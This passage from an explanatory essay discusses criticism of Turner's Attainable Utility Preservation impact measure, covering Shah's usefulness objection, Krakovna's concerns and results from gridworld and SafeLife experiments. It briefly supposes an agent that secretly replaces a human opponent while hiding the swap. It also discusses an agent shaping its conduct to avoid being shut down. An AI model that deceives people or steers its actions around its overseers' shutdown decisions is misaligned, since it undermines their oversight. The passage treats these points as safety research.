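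Replacing histories with states also changes what the penalty can detect. A commenter on the 2018 post imagined an agent that plays Go online against a friend, then secretly replaces the friend with a computer program but keeps the friend's name on the screen. The agent can no longer beat the friend, but a utility function computed only from what the screen shows from then on can't reflect the loss. Turner replied that such a function never depended on the opponent's identity. In an MDP, the state can record who is playing, so a reward can depend on that, although the agent still has to learn the difference from what it observes.

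### Would the agent do anything useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the main early criticism in the comments on Turner's post: the agent might not be able to do anything useful. Turner had listed properties that a good impact measure should have, such as working in any environment and needing no information about human values. Shah pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 for every action would stop an agent from ever acting, yet would satisfy every requirement on the list except that the measure express a natural concept.

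In Shah's example, people might be used to the paperclip device, but anything else the agent did would make them slightly more likely to shut it down. Suppose making a paperclip has a penalty of 0.0001, and shutdown would lower all attainable utilities from about 1 to 0. An action that raises the chance of shutdown by one percentage point then has a penalty of about 0.01, or 100 impact units. Shah also expected the ban on raising the impact unit to rule out about half of all actions, and Turner conceded the point.

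The broader claim was that an impact measure is unlikely to be able to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. Turner thought it was far too early to conclude this after two months of one person's work, and argued that AUP blocks certain ways of reaching a goal rather than the goal itself. Turner also expected the agent to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, because disapproval makes shutdown more likely. Shah welcomed this but replied that AUP becomes less independent of human values as it depends more on approval.

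Krakovna worried that penalizing gains could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, she largely agreed with Shah that an impact measure can't be both useful and independent of human values.

In later experiments, AUP agents did useful work in both the gridworlds and SafeLife unless λ was too large, which resolves the narrow form of the criticism. But these agents had no hard budget and no 1.01 rule, so their success doesn't show that the 2018 agent would have been useful.

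The broader claim remains open because no gridworld or SafeLife level tests a task whose intended result is itself a large change. An agent can finish these game tasks without changing much else. Shah tentatively suggested a harder case, designing a robot to care for elderly people, where a budget large enough to allow the design might also allow a catastrophe.

### Turner's later warning

Turner has since added a warning to the 2018 post, which treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. Turner now calls this a misconception and sees rewards as more like learning rates for individual pieces of experience, strengthening or weakening whatever computations produced the agent's behaviour.

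The warning doesn't affect the algebra. The crate's penalties are still 2.61 and 18, and a table of Q-values still converges under the conditions given earlier. The warning also matters less for the 2018 agent, which scores each plan and picks the one with the highest score, so its utility function is its goal by construction.

It matters more for the neural networks in SafeLife, which received the AUP reward only during training. If a network never pushes a crate into a corner then, it never receives the penalty for doing so. What it does when it first meets a corner depends on how it generalises from other penalties, which the formula doesn't determine.
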